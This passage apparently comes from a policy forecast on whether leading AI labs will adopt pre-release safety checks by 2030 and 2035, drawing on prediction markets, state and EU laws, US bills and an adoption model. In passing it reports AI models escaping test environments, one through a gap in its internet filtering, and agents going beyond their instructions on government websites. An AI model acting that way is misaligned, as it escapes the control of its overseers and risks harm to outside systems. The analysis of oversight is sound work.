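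Suppose a lab checks 50 models, five of which would cause serious harm without extra protection. The check catches four of the five and wrongly flags nine of the 45 safe ones. The lab delays all 13 and fixes the four dangerous ones, so the public sees 13 delays and one serious incident, although only four of the delays prevented serious harm.

A worthless check could produce the same public record. Suppose only one of the 50 models is dangerous and the lab picks 13 to delay at random. It would miss the dangerous model 74% of the time (37/50). In those cases, the public would again see 13 delays and one incident. To tell the two labs apart, an outsider would need to know how many models were dangerous, which is what the checks are supposed to find out.

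The same weakness applies when a company's sacrifices are used as evidence for its overall strategy. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports its approach because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. A list of sacrifices would be better evidence if it came with a list of the times staff asked for a delay and managers refused.

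Some of the best results of testing may never become public. If a tester finds a fault and an engineer fixes it the next day, there is no delay to announce and no incident to investigate. Counting only well-publicized delays would therefore make the checks look less useful than they are.

The record of failures is incomplete too. Philadelphia's police learned about the false tip because Anthropic searched its records and told them. A lab that never searches its records may appear to have a cleaner history, so ranking labs by the incidents they disclose would penalize the labs that search most thoroughly. Johnson reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped test environments that summer, so the incidents weren't limited to the two labs with the most detailed public accounts.

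Replaying an incident with the safeguards switched on gives more direct evidence about harm than a delayed release does. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Anthropic said that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three hacking incidents. Both companies were judging their own safeguards and already knew what the attacks looked like. Their conclusions are evidence that the safeguards would have stopped those particular attacks, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an unfamiliar one.

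## How adoption could stand in 2030 and 2035

Forecasters were considering whether labs would pause models long before labs announced pauses in 2026. On 30 September 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities (*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, 2023). Fifty-two people made forecasts, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no" for all three companies on 13 January 2025.

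Seeing no pauses at three labs over 15 months doesn't show that labs won't pause, and in 2026 OpenAI did restrict work on Astra because of its hacking ability. The 15 months provide only 3.75 lab-years of observation. By the rule of three, no pauses in that time is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8 pauses per lab per year (3/3.75).

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) covers a bigger step, pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The question opened on 1 March 2024 with a deadline of the end of 2025. At one point 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. By November 2025, 133 forecasters put it at 0.1%, which was reasonable with so little time left. OpenAI announced its first pause in training less than eight months after the deadline.

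Forecasters also doubted that labs would act together. In *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), Metaculus asked whether labs would jointly commit before 2026 to constraining AI's capabilities. The forecast was 10% at one point and 0.5% in November 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the frontier companies had jointly signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by August 2026. The letter might not have counted even if it had come in time, because supporting pacing doesn't necessarily commit anyone to a limit.

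The forecast on outside testing can badly mislead someone who reads only the headline. *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (will_aldred, 2024), posted on 12 March 2024, asked which labs would have outside evaluations before 2026. In September 2025, 85 forecasters gave Google DeepMind a 13% chance, Microsoft 5% and xAI 3%. A month later, 95 forecasters gave Google DeepMind 20%. But Google DeepMind did use outside testers before releasing models, so the low figures make sense only if forecasters expected judges to demand a stricter kind of evaluation, or more proof than the company had published.

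### Did OpenAI or DeepMind pause all large training runs?

Sempere included a three-star tournament question on whether OpenAI or DeepMind would announce by the end of 2026 that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". OpenAI has made two announcements that might count.

In August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. This probably isn't enough for a yes, because OpenAI defined the pause by the purpose of the models, not the size of the runs, and because smaller-scale training and some training of Astra continued.

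The second pause, in late September, comes closer. OpenAI stopped training its latest models a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI develops. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment by finding a gap in its internet filtering.

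A strict judge would still say no, because OpenAI named no size above which all runs had to stop. A judge who went by the question's purpose, to find out whether a leading lab would stop its most advanced training for safety reasons, could reasonably say yes. The second reading seems better, but the question is loose enough that careful people could disagree. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining doesn't count toward Sempere's question, which names only OpenAI and DeepMind. The similar question on Metaculus included Anthropic but closed almost a year too early to count it.

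### Forecasts for later dates

Several open Metaculus questions cover the years up to 2036. The figures below are from autumn 2025, before the incidents and pauses of 2026.

| Event | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 60% | 49 |
| The US adopts a federal law, regulation or executive order requiring safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 | 25% | 114 |
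| The US government has formal power to veto the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 | 10% | 128 |
| At least one leading lab has no internal safety team | 64% in 2026, 37% in 2030, 20% in 2036 | 35 |
| Every frontier lab is working with another on safety research on 1 January 2030 | 7% | 37 |

The first row comes from *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), a question that opened on 23 January 2025. A single exception is enough for a yes, so a 60% chance of yes doesn't necessarily mean poor adoption. If companies release 20 frontier models in 2029 and each has a 4.5% chance of going without an outside evaluation, the chance that at least one does is about 60% (1 − 0.955^20 ≈ 0.60). The forecast is therefore compatible with outside testing of more than 95% of frontier models, but also with one lab refusing all outside testing.

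The questions on safety teams and joint research have the same weakness, because their answers depend on the least careful lab, whereas an adoption rate describes the whole group.

Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) gives the forecast for a federal requirement as 35% in August 2025, ten points above the October figure. In May 2026, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance of a new federal safety requirement during 2026 at 26%. That question is broader, since a duty to report incidents would be enough. Both forecasts came before the summer's incidents and the bills that followed, so they are a poor guide to what people would predict now.

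### Laws that already require checks

The strongest reason to expect wider adoption is that governments have begun turning voluntary promises into legal requirements. Three sets of rules matter most for the leading labs.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined in a similar way | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
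| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents |
| Enforcement | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
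| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The European code of practice gives companies that sign it an agreed way to show that they meet their legal duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. The code goes further than either state law on the content of the checks. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also send a report on a model to the EU's AI Office before release and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators.

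California leaves much more to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law: companies know the most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted a similar approach. It suits a field in which the best tests change every few months. It also makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own written safety framework.

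This gives companies a reason to write less demanding frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to break. California still has choices to make in carrying out the law, including how detailed a framework must be and which companies to cover. If the state accepts vague frameworks, the law could increase the number of labs with a policy while making the policies worse.

The size of the penalties also matters. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while the maximum for a single violation in California is $1 million. The California fine is trivial compared with the value of releasing a model a week earlier, although a company might fear the publicity more than the fine.

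Rules based on the computing power used in training may also miss important models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, and DeepSeek's V3 was below the European threshold. As labs learn to train better models with less computing power, a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the models it was meant for unless lawmakers lower it or add a test of what models can do.

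The first date for Sempere's questions about legal requirements is 2026. One question is whether the US, the EU, China, South Korea, Japan or Canada will require risk assessments before deployment. The answer is yes for the EU and, on a generous reading, for China, because of its security assessments. The US has no such federal law, and it's unclear from the question whether a state law would be enough.

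State laws could also lose some of their force. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department set up a task force to do so in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. Federal judges now have to decide how much the federal government can limit these laws. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

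### The federal government's voluntary measures

The Trump administration has nevertheless moved towards more oversight. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to new models before release. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the order the administration's most significant step in that direction. If a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. This is apparently meant to let officials protect power grids and other vital systems before attackers have anything similar.

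On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews will fall in January.

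The accord could quickly raise the number of labs with outside reviewers, and it covers xAI, which didn't take part in METR's assessment of four companies. But the auditors may not be able to do much. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm inexperienced in AI and showing it very little.

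Sempere asks whether, by 2027, a single private organisation will audit labs for power-seeking risks with the agreement of at least half of the leading labs outside China. METR is close. Its assessment of rogue deployments covered four of the nine non-Chinese companies (44%) on the longer list of possible leading labs. If each company in the accord hires a different auditor, more labs will be audited, but a single organisation still might not reach half.

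### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the draft of six months earlier.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Standards and approval |
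|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards before release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and it would have the largest effect on the checks outsiders know least about. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research.

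The draft bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For the delayed measures to affect adoption at the end of 2030, the bill would have to become law by the end of June 2029.

Congress has less time than it seems to pass a law that would affect the 2030 figure. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the Associated Press reports that they want to prevent the worst harms from AI (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). But Trump could veto their bills, and has said that the United States won't be "putting on brakes". If he blocked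 a strong bill throughout his term, his successor would have about five months to sign one in time to affect the 2030 figure. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections and several more Congresses, so failure to pass a law before 2030 would be much weaker evidence about adoption in 2035.

Voluntary checks can also become mandatory in practice without a new law, if companies come to believe that they can't release a model until officials are satisfied. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But a later administration could drop the checks just as easily, because no statute requires them.

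### What could hold adoption back

Competition weakened even the June order before Trump signed it. An earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump called off the signing because he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. It's hard to see why officials would need up to 90 days to find dangers under one draft and only 30 under the next, though supporters of the shorter review can argue that it still gives officials time to find the worst problems.

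The same pressure exists between companies, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both require less when a rival is careless. Such clauses make a bad test result less likely to stop a release, but the lab still counts as having adopted the check because it has a policy and may still run the test.

Labs can also abandon a practice, as Anthropic did with its firm promise to pause. A company that drops an expensive check while nothing has gone wrong may face no obvious consequence. Dropping one looks much worse after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so labs may strengthen or weaken their promises depending on whether there has been a recent incident.

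New labs without a policy would lower the adoption rate even if every existing lab kept its promises. At the end of 2025, five of the eight best-documented labs (63%) had a policy on risk assessment before release. If two companies with no policy joined the group, the rate would fall to 50%. The rate could also rise to 100% without any company changing what it does, if the record for computation rose so fast that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were no longer within a factor of 100 of it and dropped out of the group.

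### A simple projection

A small model shows how the gains and losses add up. Suppose that each year some of the labs without a check adopt it, and some of the labs with the check drop it:

> next year's share = share × (1 − yearly drop rate) + (1 − share) × yearly take-up rate

These numbers are invented to show how the model works. Suppose 60% of leading labs have the check at the end of 2026, and each year 20% of the labs without it adopt it and 5% of the labs with it drop it. At the end of 2027, 57% of leading labs have kept the check (60% × 0.95) and another 8% have adopted it (40% × 0.20), so the share is 65%. The share reaches about 74% at the end of 2030 and 78% at the end of 2035.

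Growth slows because fewer labs remain to adopt the check while more have it to lose. The share approaches a ceiling at which gains and losses balance, and this equals the take-up rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Here it is 80% (0.20/0.25). The starting share has almost no effect on the figure for 2035, but the two rates have a very large one:

| Yearly take-up | Yearly drop | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Long-run level |
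|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| 5% | 10% | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| 40% | 2% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

Nobody has enough data to choose between these rows. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the three of the eight labs without a safety framework at the end of 2025, still had none in July 2026. That is consistent with an adoption rate well above zero. If each of the three had a 20% chance of adopting a framework in a year, there would be a 51% chance that none did so in a whole year (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). It would take many years of records to tell a rate of 20% from one of 10%, and the rates would probably change in the meantime.

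The model also counts strict and weak policies the same. It can be run separately for written policies, tests that labs carry out and tests by outsiders, and the rates for each may differ. Publishing a policy takes little effort and withdrawing it is embarrassing, so policies should have high take-up and low drop rates. Running an expensive study on every AI model should have low take-up and high drop rates, because it takes more effort and is less embarrassing to stop.

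### Why change is likely to come in jumps

A smooth curve suits a group of thousands of companies, but there may be only eight leading labs. Each lab then accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so a share of exactly 74% is impossible. Chance also matters more in such a small group. If each of the eight labs independently had a 74% chance of having the check in 2030, the actual share would typically differ from 74% by about 15.5 percentage points (√(0.74 × 0.26/8) ≈ 0.155).

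The labs' decisions aren't independent, either, because the labs face the same laws, compete for the same customers and read about the same incidents. Suppose that five of eight labs have a check, that none changes its practice voluntarily, and that each year brings a 10% chance of a law requiring all eight to have it. The chance of such a law within four years is about 34% (1 − 0.9^4). The expected share at the end of 2030 is then about 75%, almost the same as in the first projection, but the actual share would be either 63% or 100%.

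A forecaster should therefore spread the probability over distinct outcomes instead of giving a single figure. The same applies to the resolution council, whose members might be tempted to settle on a moderate number when the evidence is poor.

A Chinese law might raise adoption more than any other single law. Of the eight labs, the three without a framework are all in China, and a requirement there to test for severe dangers could take adoption from 63% to 100% at once. An American law would do less, because it would most easily reach the five labs that already have policies. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights that Americans can download without dealing with the company, and a US regulator would have trouble forcing a developer in China to test them first. Condon reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers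 and coordinate on safety. That agreement is far short of a common testing rule, but it could lead to one.

A large incident could have the same effect without a law. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their monitoring within weeks. An incident that killed people would put much more pressure on every lab at once, including those that have published nothing so far.

### Four scenarios

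Each share below is the proportion of leading labs with a policy of assessing severe risks before releasing an AI model. The shares are rough judgements, not results from the model above.

| Scenario | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules in most major countries | 85–100% | 95–100% | Congress passes a strong bill by mid-2029; China's security assessments add biological weapons and cyberattacks; the EU fines a leading lab |
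| Voluntary plateau | 55–75% | 55–80% | Companies meet the accord's deadlines, but no auditor can stop a release; Chinese labs still publish no frameworks |
| Retreat | 30–50% | 20–45% | Labs invoke their rivals' behaviour to lower safeguards; system cards come late or not at all; courts or Congress void the state laws |
| Crowded frontier | 35–55% | 30–60% | Cheaper training brings many new labs within reach of the record; most of them publish weights and no policy |

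The voluntary plateau looks most likely for 2030 because it requires nothing new to happen. Labs that already have safety policies would keep them, helped by the laws in California, New York and Europe, and most other labs would see little reason to adopt them. The plateau is less likely to last until 2035, because nine years is a long time for AI to advance without either an incident that forces governments to act or a legal fight that settles who can regulate it.

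All six companies in the White House accord may well hire auditors by the end of December 2026. That would look like progress, but it wouldn't help tell the scenarios apart, because the companies would do so both on the way to binding rules and on a plateau. A better sign will come the first time an auditor objects to a release. If the company waits, or a regulator makes it wait, voluntary audits are turning into something stronger. If the company goes ahead and the auditor can't say why it objected, the audit is mostly for show.

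A full retreat would probably be hard to see at first. Labs have reasons to keep a published policy even after they stop taking it seriously, so the share with a policy could stay at 63% while their tests got shorter. Better measures would be how many tests a lab repeats from one model to the next, how long outsiders get to test a model, and how often the lab publishes its report by release day. The average length of a system card is less useful because labs can easily pad it.

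If many more labs reach the frontier, the adoption rate could fall even as more models than ever go through serious checks. Suppose the five labs with policies still serve 90% of users, and seven small labs without policies serve the rest. Adoption would be 42% by labs and 90% by users. The share of labs matters more for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, while the share of users is a better guide to everyday harms such as flattery or bad medical advice.

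Adoption of the other checks would change at different rates. At the end of 2025, only one of the eight labs clearly tested for manipulation in full, but the European code already covers it, so adoption could rise sharply even on a plateau. Assessments before internal use depend much more on new laws. California requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from using models internally, but only the SAFE AI Act would place government testers at labs before staff start using a model. None of the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would make labs open their models to researchers from rival labs, and that check could easily still be rare in 2035.

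By 2035 governments, rather than companies, may run some of the leading AI labs. Sempere's list includes questions on whether a government will have carried out the largest training run by 2030, and whether the US government will nationalise an AI lab by 2035. A government project might test its models more thoroughly than any company does now but publish none of the results. Without published results, judges would have to guess or record a "no" for the lab whose checks mattered most.
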